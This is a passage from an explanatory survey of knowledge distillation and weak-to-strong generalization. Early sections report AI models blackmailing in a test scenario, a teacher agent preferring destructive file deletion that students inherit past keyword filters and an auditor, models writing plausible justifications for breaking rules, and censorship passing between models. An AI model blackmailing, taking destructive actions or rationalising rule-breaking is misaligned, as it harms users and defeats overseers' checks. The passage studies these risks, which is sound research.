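Gemini 3 Flash had all three traits after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from written example answers. To find out where the traits came from, the team took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without them. They collected several sets of answers to these prompts and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

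The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on the answers in Olmo's own data, which two other models had written. Changing the prompts had not removed either trait. In results with two more teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, students also tended to show more of a trait when their teacher had more of it. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

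The team doubts that subliminal learning explains these results, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues' findings make that argument less conclusive, but they also suggest that transfer between unrelated models is usually weak. The students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they did not simply copy their teachers' rates either.

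### Why removing the bad examples did not work

If a few bad examples caused a trait, deleting them should remove it. The DeepMind team looked for such examples among the 10,000 prompts. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. The trait appeared when the training data used Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers for only those prompts and Olmo's for the rest, and it went away when Olmo's answers replaced Gemini's on those prompts alone.

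Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Without examples involving dates in the training data, the student's treatment of dates depends on the other 9,000 or so answers, which still come from Gemini. Replacement answers train it on a different behaviour. Similarly, the yellow-square bias studied by Salman and colleagues persisted with clean images but not with images that contradicted it. The team thinks that Gemini's readiness to role-play leads to blackmail, and that date confusion fits so well with the rest of Gemini's behaviour that the student acquires it without examples.

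Open models gave similar results. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in almost every run of the test, and Nemotron 3 Super in about 5%. After training on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts, Nemotron blackmailed in 26% of runs. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left the rate at 26%, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers with answers from a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 9%. A Qwen model also picked up negative emotion from Gemma 3 27B, even after a language model had removed every answer it judged even slightly distressed. However, the same Qwen model did not learn to blackmail from Gemma 4.

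Filtering works better when a distinct group of examples teaches the behaviour. In one test, OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers 19% of the time after training on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. A language model judge flagged 97% of the bad examples, and removing everything it flagged cut the rate to zero. The same approach failed on OLMo 3's ordinary fine-tuning data, which teaches general habits such as presenting both sides of an issue. Removing the 10% or even 25% of examples most closely linked to a habit was usually no better than removing examples at random. Refusing requests was the main exception. Many of these habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone, perhaps because training on any assistant's answers brings out a set of behaviours the model had already learned in pretraining.

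Filtering can add a signal to the data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave a teacher agent a preference for destructive actions, such as deleting a file instead of archiving it. The agent then worked on safe tasks that did not call for deletion, and keyword filters removed the records that mentioned deletion. The student still inherited the preference. An automated auditor that read the records one at a time did not prevent this, since a pattern the filter leaves across the collection may not be visible in any single record.

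Motivated reasoning also makes written reasoning hard to filter. Models trained with rewards that conflict with rules they receive later often write plausible justifications for breaking those rules and play down the harm. A filter that looks for openly harmful text could miss these justifications, and a student trained on them might learn to justify its actions in the same way.

### Does political censorship pass to the student?

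Language models developed in China often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or answer with the government's position. Many developers elsewhere train their own models on these models' outputs, so it matters whether the student models also learn to censor.

The students that DeepSeek itself made from R1 show little of R1's censorship. The study *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored with a refusal or a stock answer favourable to China. The six R1-Distill models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of these prompts. DeepSeek had trained them on about 800,000 examples, and the researchers think these may have included a few censored answers.

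A few censored examples are enough to make a student censor its answers if they concentrate on one subject. The same researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. The student censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. With only ten censored answers, the censorship rate was 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal. Censorship also spread to questions about other sensitive subjects. The training data did show the trait, but in fewer than 3% of the examples, and a developer who looked only at the usual test scores would not have noticed the censorship.

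*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found traces of censorship in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the students that showed almost none in *R1dacted*. The model tended to skip its reasoning on sensitive questions, and adjusting its activations made it reason and answer more openly. It was built on Qwen, which is also a Chinese model, so the behaviour may not have come from R1.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study from the company CTGT, reported that censorship did not transfer when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was trained on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers paired each sensitive question about China with a similar one about another country, such as Tiananmen with the 1980 Gwangju massacre in South Korea, and had four language models score the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 political pairs, the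 teacher scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese questions. The gap for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards, which is no significant change. CTGT, which sells customised models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, has a commercial interest in distilled models, though Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the ones it sells do not use Chinese models. Semafor also notes that the study covers a single pair of models and does not explain why the censorship failed to transfer.

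Another experiment with open models had the opposite result. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects that China censors. Llama-3.2-3B, an American model that had only been through pretraining, denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, Llama denied about 35%. The researchers had removed the only four training examples that a classifier found to be related to sensitive Chinese subjects. Broader political content may still have carried the trait, so this is not clear evidence of subliminal learning.

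The two students differed in ways that could explain the conflict. GPT-OSS-120B was already an assistant with its own way of answering political questions, and it trained only on finance. The Llama model had no settled way of answering anything, and it learned one from Qwen across a wide range of subjects. If these differences are the reason, censorship should transfer most easily when a Chinese teacher supplies the answers that first turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

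### Traits that appear only on the target distribution

In many of these experiments, the transfer set contained nothing about the trait that later appeared in the student. A student of the owl-loving teacher would look normal on a test with more lists of numbers, because its preference only affects its answers when someone asks about animals. So, as with shortcuts, testing on held-back examples from the transfer set can't rule out inherited traits. Developers have to test the student on the kind of questions it will get in use. It also helps to test for traits related to the teacher's, because the student of a teacher that likes emerald may prefer green.

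Once developers know about a trait, they can add suitable examples from another teacher to counter it. In the Llama experiment, adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma 3 27B reduced the share of denied facts from more than 30% to about 5%. Adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

A test can miss a trait, even with the right questions, if the rest of the prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, with its standard system prompt in place, on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. At the most favourable LoRA rank, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. When they trained with a prompt about ChatGPT instead, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt and 0.9%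 with Qwen's standard prompt.

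## Can a student do better than a teacher that is wrong?

A student can avoid repeating some of its teacher's errors, most easily when those errors are random. Suppose the second hospital's engineers train a student on their own scans, using the teacher's labels, and a fifth of those labels are wrong. If the errors are random, most scans similar to a mislabelled one have correct labels. A student that treats nine similar scans alike gives them all their most common label, which is wrong only if the teacher misread at least five of them. If the errors are independent, this happens 2% of the time, and the rate falls to 0.04% for groups of 25 scans.

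Now suppose the teacher mislabels every scan from one machine, which produces a fifth of the hospital's scans, and labels the rest correctly. Its accuracy is still 80%. A student that can recognise that machine's scans learns to repeat the teacher's errors on them, and more labels from the teacher do not help. A student that cannot tell the machines apart avoids the errors, because the correct labels on the other machines' scans outnumber the wrong ones. Whether a student surpasses its teacher therefore depends on the pattern of the teacher's errors and on whether the student can learn that pattern.

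### Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers at OpenAI took up this question because they expected AI systems to outgrow the humans who supervise them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a weak model in the human's place. Their title is the name for what happens when a capable student trained on a weaker teacher's labels ends up better than that teacher. The experiment has three steps:

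1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the teacher, and it labels a new set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the teacher's labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached.

The result is a single number:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

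The gap recovered is 1 if the teacher's labels work as well as true ones, 0 if the student only matches the teacher, and negative if the student is worse. For example, AlexNet, an old image classifier, scored 56.6% on ImageNet. A newer network that had learned its features from unlabelled images by a method called DINO scored 74.9% when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The gap recovered is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%.

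On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of it. Students trained as reward models usually recovered about 10%.

### Imitating the supervisor

A student trained on a teacher's labels may learn to predict those labels, including the wrong ones. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models often agreed with the teacher at a higher rate than the teacher was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. The experiments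 were designed to study a student that starts closer to the truth than its teacher, a case Tiapkin and colleagues considered unlikely.

As a remedy, Burns and colleagues mixed the student's own answer into its training target:

target = (1 − α) · teacher's label + α · student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans towards "yes", and α is 0.75, the target is 0.825. The student can then keep its answer despite the teacher's label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was only a little stronger than the teacher. The method relies on the student's own answers being good, which is less certain when the data are unfamiliar to the student too.

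Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. In one set, the teachers were simple classifiers that used some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the teachers. When the researchers flipped labels at random instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

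In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the remedy, and from around 80% to 5% with it. In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers warn that this may not last, because future models trained on human text could be very good at predicting human errors.

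### How disagreement limits the gain

For some models, the gain has a guaranteed minimum. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Errors are mean squared differences from the truth, and the misfit is the mean squared difference between student and teacher that remains after training. The proof is geometric:

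1. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Training picks the function in the set closest to the teacher.
2. The truth is in the set too. Any step from the student towards the truth therefore stays in the set, and cannot bring the student closer to the teacher.
3. Teacher, student and truth then form a triangle with an angle of at least 90° at the student. The square of the side from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squares.

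Suppose the truth is y = x, the teacher's answer is x², and the student is a straight line.

| Training and test inputs | Student | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.0333 | 0.0056 | 0.0278 |
| 2 to 3 | 5x − 37/6 | 16.0333 | 0.0056 | 16.0278 |

Between 0 and 1, the student removes a sixth of the teacher's error. Between 2 and 3, it removes only about one part in 2,900, although the theorem still holds and the student could represent the truth perfectly. This is because a student gains only from errors it cannot copy, and the teacher's curve in that range is almost a straight line, which the student can copy almost perfectly.

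Engineers can measure the misfit without true labels, but they cannot check that the truth is within the student's reach. The set is convex if they train only the last layer of a network, but usually not if they train all of it. For classifiers trained with KL divergence, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a weaker result without the convexity condition:

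|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C · √misfit

C is a positive constant. The student can now be better or worse than the teacher. Training reduces the misfit, so it also reduces the largest possible gain. A similar bound applies to calibration, so a student that closely matches an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident too.

### Where useful disagreement comes from

In linear models, part of a student's gain over its teacher can come from regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small so that it fits less of the noise in its training labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student with a suitable penalty can beat a teacher whose penalty was too weak, by removing some of the noise the teacher had fitted. If the teacher's penalty was at or above the best value, a student with the same kind of penalty cannot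 beat the teacher, but a student with a kind of penalty better suited to the task can beat even a well-tuned teacher.

Pretraining is a more powerful source of improvement. In another of Moniri and Hassani's models, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part, but the student learns that part from the teacher and already knows the hard part from pretraining. Charikar and colleagues compare such a student to someone who speaks several languages and is learning Italian. The teacher's labels need only indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task requires.

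It also helps if the student knows different things from the teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses data in which some groups are more or less common than in the test data. Its theory separates errors due to noisy labels from errors due to misleading correlations, and predicts that a student picks up less of the teacher's information about groups when the two models represent that information differently. Ojha and colleagues' experiment with a teacher and student of very different designs was consistent with this prediction.

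### Weak teachers for language models

Even a small teacher can help a larger student when the student also trains on real data. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text, using both the real next token and a teacher's probabilities as targets. The table compares this student with the same student trained without a teacher. The first two measures are based on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Positive numbers are improvements.

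| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Text like the training data | Eleven other collections of text | Accuracy on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 10 billion | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

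A teacher of the same size and training as the student improved every measure. Smaller teachers improved only some, and needed a low weight relative to the data. Lu and Liu tried six weights and reported the best for each measure, which exaggerates small gains. Training on the teacher's probabilities alone was generally worse than mixing them with the data. The students improved more on unfamiliar text than on familiar, but the real next tokens corrected the teacher's errors throughout training, which is not possible with an unlabelled transfer set.

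Without true data, copying a weaker model can make a strong student worse. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore transfers the difference between two weak models, one of which is better at the task, instead of copying either. Suppose reinforcement learning raised a small model's probability of a good step from 0.2 to 0.4, and a stronger student gives that step 0.6. Copying the trained small model would lower the student's probability to 0.4. But training multiplied the small model's odds by 2.67, and multiplying the student's odds by the same factor raises its probability to 0.8.

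*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies this idea to JustRL-1.5B, the teacher in Cui and colleagues' successful run, and reports that the teacher's improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to students that already outperformed it. The direction in which training moved a weak model may still be useful even when the model's answers are wrong, but it could also mislead a student on data unlike the weak model's training tasks.

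### Weak teachers on unfamiliar data

Burns and colleagues drew the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data from the same distribution. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the AlexNet experiment with a distribution shift. AlexNet had trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs but labelled photographs with one of 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur or frost. They then trained and tested the student, a DINO network, on photographs with the same type of corruption.

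On uncorrupted photographs, the student recovered 74% of the gap, but on 11 of the 19 types of corruption it did worse than its teacher, AlexNet. The count of 11 comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The student did worse than AlexNet on six types when the researchers used AlexNet unchanged, and on 14 when they first retrained its last layer. The table gives accuracy for some types in the second version. The researchers propose a remedy called RAVEN.

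| Accuracy (%) | Teacher | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated colours | 44.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
| JPEG compression | 35.7 | 35.0 | 36.3 | 53.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 40.1 |
| Frost | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 36.9 |
| Glass blur | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 31.8 |

The student never fell more than two points below its teacher, but it missed out on a much larger gain in accuracy. When trained on true labels, it could classify 40% of the noisy photographs correctly, so its pretrained features still worked on them. The teacher's labels were wrong 95% of the time, too often for the student to learn to use those features.

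### RAVEN

Under a shift, some weak teachers are much better than others. Jeon and colleagues saw this among 20 weak models with different random seeds, much as D'Amour and colleagues had with their image classifiers. RAVEN tries to find the better teachers without true labels:

1. Train several weak teachers, usually three, with different random seeds.
2. Select the easy examples, those on which all the teachers choose the same class. Train the student on these first, using the plain average of the teachers' predictions as the target.
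3. Switch to all the examples. The target becomes Σ θᵢfᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is teacher i's prediction and the weights θᵢ add up to one.
4. Alternate between two small updates. One moves the student towards the target, and the other adjusts the weights to bring the target closer to the student.

In the second update, the loss is Σ θᵢCᵢ, where Cᵢ is the cross-entropy between teacher i's predictions and the student's. This loss falls when weight moves to the teacher whose predictions agree best with the student's. If the student were untrained, the weight would move to whichever teacher happened to match its initial predictions, so RAVEN starts with the easy examples and fixed weights.

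The next table shows results on other shifts. The first five rows give accuracy, and the last gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Shift | Teacher | Plain training | Equal weights | RAVEN | True labels | Gap recovered by RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 | 16% |
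| Tissue slides, new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 | 21% |
| Satellite images, new period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 | 10% |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 86% |
| Medical exams, India to US | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 36.4 | 19% |
| Preferences, helpful to harmless | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 59% |

The students were a larger DINO network for images and language models with 7 or 70 billion parameters for text. Plain training beat the teacher in most rows, so a shift does not always prevent weak-to-strong generalization. RAVEN was the best method in every row, though it barely beat plain training on the medical exams. The share of the gap recovered can be misleading when compared across tasks. RAVEN recovered 86% of the gap on product reviews by gaining 3.8 points, but a gain of 9 points on wildlife photographs was only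 16% of a much wider gap. On the three image tasks, it recovered an average of 16.1% of the gap, compared with 10.4% for equal weights, and the student remained far below its performance with true labels.

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher. On the image tasks, its students were about as accurate as students trained only on the best teacher, which a developer could not have identified without true labels. The adjustable weights helped more than the easy start, but the two worked best together.

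### When the teachers share an error

RAVEN cannot correct an error that all the teachers share. Because the teachers' labels agree, RAVEN counts the mislabeled example as easy and trains the student on it first. Reweighting the teachers afterwards doesn't help, since any weighted average of identical wrong labels is the same wrong label. Teachers that differ only in their random seeds learned from the same data, so they are likely to share any shortcut in that data.

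RAVEN can also favor the wrong teachers when they are in the majority. Suppose two teachers give the correct class a probability of 0.1 and the third gives it 0.9. The student learns to match their average, 0.37. Its cross-entropy is then 0.51 with each of the wrong teachers and 0.95 with the right one. If this pattern holds across the data, RAVEN moves weight away from the right teacher. Jeon and colleagues' explanation of why the method works assumes that the teachers' combined prediction usually matches the best teacher's. On frost and glass blur, RAVEN's students remained worse than the weak teachers.

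True labels from another dataset can help expose shared errors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use a teacher's internal activations to predict whether its answer was right. They trained the network on one labelled set of multiple-choice questions, applied it to five other sets, and kept only the answers it rated most trustworthy. The teacher, with 1 billion parameters, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and a student with 13 billion parameters answered 73.8% correctly before training.

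| Labels used to train the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher's answers, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Answers on which two teachers agreed | 76.7% |
| Answers the network trusted | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

The advantage was smaller on competition mathematics. A student with 8 billion parameters reached 26.6% when trained on trusted answers, 26.0% on a random selection of answers and 27.4% on true labels. The network's judgements generalised to new questions in the same format, but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

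## How can one tell that a teacher is out of its depth?

A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still less accurate than it would have been without one. Suppose a student classifies 85% of the second hospital's scans correctly, compared with the teacher's 80%. If the same network would have reached 88% by training only on the few scans the second hospital has labelled, learning from the teacher lowered its accuracy by three percentage points.

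Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define negative transfer by this comparison. Let R be the error on the target distribution, A the training method, S the source data and T the target data. Then

negative transfer gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

and negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. They studied source data rather than teachers, but the definition also works if S stands for a teacher's outputs. Both runs must use the same method. If each side could use the best possible method, the gap could never be positive, because a method that uses the source can always ignore it.

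In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on product pictures from Amazon for use on photographs taken with an SLR camera. They distorted a share of the source pictures and assigned random labels to an equal share, chosen independently. The table shows the gap in percentage points for DANN, a method that trains a network to represent source and target images alike. Negative numbers mean the source data helped.

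| Target training images with labels | No corruption | 30% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

Even badly corrupted source data helped when there were no target labels, because the alternative was little better than guessing. With labels for half of the target images, even the clean source data did harm. The same teacher may therefore help a developer who has no labels and harm one who has many. Wang and colleagues saw no negative transfer with two very similar collections of photographs when they distorted the images but left the labels correct.

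One remedy is a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D(x, y) that an input and its label came from the target rather than the source. Each source example is then weighted by D / (1 − D), which estimates how many times as common it is in the target as in the source. The weight is 1 when D = 0.5 and 0.25 when D = 0.2. With 90% corruption and labels for 30% of the target images, this weighting and a related change to DANN raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6%, slightly above the 79.7% reached without source data. With no target labels, the gain in average accuracy on this task was only 0.1 points.

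Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of negative transfer that the gap may be impossible to compute without target labels. Developers then need another way to tell whether the teacher is unreliable.

### A small labelled sample

The most dependable check is to label some inputs from the target distribution, which works for every kind of shift because it measures the teacher's errors directly. If the teacher's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 random scans has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A drop from 90% to 80% is 2.5 times that, so 100 labels are usually enough to detect it.

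Measuring the negative transfer gap takes more labels, since two students often differ by only a few points. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 10% of scans, and one is 2 points more accurate overall. With 100 labels, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. It takes about 1,560 labels to reduce the standard error to 0.8 points, which would make the 2-point difference 2.5 standard errors.

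An average can also hide where the errors are. A machine that produces 5% of the scans contributes about five to a random sample of 100, too few to show that the teacher misreads most of that machine's scans. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves that when a language model labels online comments, its overall agreement with a few hundred trusted labels puts almost no limit on how wrong a conclusion drawn from its labels can be. One such conclusion is whether comments become more toxic deeper in a thread, and checking agreement separately at each depth would answer that question. The second hospital's engineers should likewise sample each machine and age group separately.

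Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculated what reliability in every class costs. They studied classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which must contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time for each class. For their procedure to guarantee this with 95% confidence without simply including a class in every set, it needs at least

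log(0.05 / 2K) / log(0.9)

labelled examples per class, where K is the number of classes. That is 42 per class for two classes and 79 per class for 100, or 7,900 in total. Halving the permitted error in the cut-offs that decide which labels enter the set takes about four times as many labels.

When few labels are available, unlabelled data can improve estimates of a model's performance. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a few labels with the predictions of several classifiers on unlabelled inputs. For classifiers built from language models, the method's estimates of performance were 2.3 times as accurate as those from the labels alone. Filling in the missing labels by a vote among the classifiers gave a 1.3-fold improvement.

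### The limit of tests without labels

In the earlier X-ray example, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it had a shadow on their scans. The teacher gave a patient with a shadow a 31% chance of pneumonia, so it predicted "no pneumonia" for everyone and was right for the 90% of home patients who did not have it.

Suppose half the scans at a new hospital show a shadow. The hospital may have more patients with shadows, with each shadow as likely as before to indicate pneumonia, which is covariate shift. Or pneumonia may be more common there, which is label shift.

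| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow | 50% | 50% |
| Pneumonia among patients with a shadow | 31% | 80% |
| Pneumonia among patients without one | 3% | 20% |
| Teacher's accuracy | 83% | 50% |

The scans and the teacher's answers are the same in both cases. Any test that uses only the labelled home data, the unlabelled target scans and the teacher must therefore give the same result in both, even though the teacher is much worse in one of them.

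*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine P(y | x) on the target. P(y | x) is the rule that links inputs to labels, so estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Han and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction sets, which holds even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and randomised methods. In an example from *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), no amount of such data is enough to determine which of two features a classifier should use.

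An assumption about the shift can remove the ambiguity. If the engineers know that only the mix of patients has changed, they can estimate the teacher's accuracy at the second hospital by reweighting its errors at the first. Suppose older patients make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and 60% of the second's, and the teacher is right on 97% of younger patients and 87% of older ones. Its accuracy falls from 95% at the first hospital to 91% at the second. But if the second hospital's scanners also produce a kind of image that never occurred at the first, the engineers have no examples of it to reweight, and the true accuracy could be 80%.

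### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input is, so that a developer can discard the teacher's labels on the strangest ones. One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the activations e(x) in the teacher's last hidden layer. If μ_c is their average over training examples of class c and Σ is their covariance, the score is

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

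which is large when the activations are far from those of every known class. Other detectors use the teacher's outputs, for instance by flagging inputs on which its highest probability is low.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither kind of method measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that help separate its own classes. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, it represented the dogs much like cats. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

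Detectors that use a model's outputs, when set to pass 95% of familiar images, also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 ImageNet models. With a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the inputs from two other datasets passed. Combining the two kinds of detector did not consistently help, and errors fell only slowly as models got larger. Training a model to be unsure about a collection of strange images improved detection of most new classes, but it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the classes the model knew.

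A developer who already has a batch of target inputs can do better by training a classifier to separate them from home inputs. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier like this on the teacher's activations to find the best result that any detector using those activations could achieve. It did much better than the ordinary detectors but still made mistakes on the hardest images. A classifier trained on the raw inputs could also use differences that the teacher's activations leave out.

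Even a perfect detector would only identify unfamiliar inputs, which the teacher may still handle correctly. For example, it may read scans from a new machine correctly although they look different. And if the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change, as in concept shift, a detector that uses only inputs can't notice the change. Wang and colleagues' discriminator can respond to it because it also uses labels, but this requires labels from the target.

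### Confidence and entropy

Because calibration seldom survives a shift, a teacher's average confidence is a poor estimate of its accuracy on new data. Garg and colleagues therefore use confidence in a different way, called average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the teacher's accuracy on labelled home data, for example 95%.
2. Find the threshold that 95% of the home inputs exceed in confidence.
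3. Estimate the target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold.

If 82% of the second hospital's scans exceed the threshold, the method estimates that the teacher is 82% accurate there. The share above the threshold has to fall by as much as accuracy does, but the teacher's probabilities don't have to be correct. On a range of image and language datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It can detect shifts that lower the teacher's confidence, but it fails when the teacher is confidently wrong, and it would give the same estimate for both versions of the pneumonia example.

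The usefulness of confidence as a signal also depends on the model. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared language models on many prediction tasks. GPT-4o's average confidence on a task's unlabelled examples correlated strongly with its performance on that task. For smaller models, most of the measures tested had little relation to performance.

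Some ways of correcting a model's confidence work better than others after a distribution shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence using agreement between answers instead of labels. When the language of the questions changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 for its best method and 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. A variant that adjusted the token probabilities was very accurate on familiar data, but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

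High entropy in a teacher's answer is also hard to interpret. The input may be ambiguous, in which case the spread of probability is useful information, or it may be unlike anything the teacher has seen. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by blending pairs of photographs. It compared the teacher's prediction for each blend with its predictions for the two originals, mixed in the same proportions. The divergence between them measures how much the blend's unfamiliarity affects the teacher, and this effect dominated what the teacher supplied to the student.

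Training on the blends still made students more accurate and much less overconfident, although the students also trained on blended true labels. High entropy can therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar to the teacher, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher's answer will harm the student.

If the transfer set has labels, a developer can check whether the teacher's answer on each input is correct, as well as how confident it is. *JetCoRD* (2026), a system for classifying sprays of particles in physics experiments, gives a teacher's answer a reliability of 0 if it contradicts the label. Otherwise the reliability is σ(5m), where m is the gap between the teacher's two highest scores. Since m is never negative, a correct answer always gets at least 0.5, even if those two scores are almost equal.

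### Disagreement

When two models disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of inputs on which they disagree. If two teachers disagree on 30% of the second hospital's scans, their average error rate is at least 15%, and calculating this requires no labels or assumptions about the shift. But disagreement does not show which teacher is wrong, and both may be making the same mistake on scans where they agree.

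Under some conditions, agreement between models can also predict their accuracy. Earlier work found that when many models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on home data, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when this happens, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on new data, plotted against their rates on home data, lie close to the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can find the line from agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

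For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of home scans and 75% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 94% and 81%. The line through these points is

new = 1.5 × home − 60

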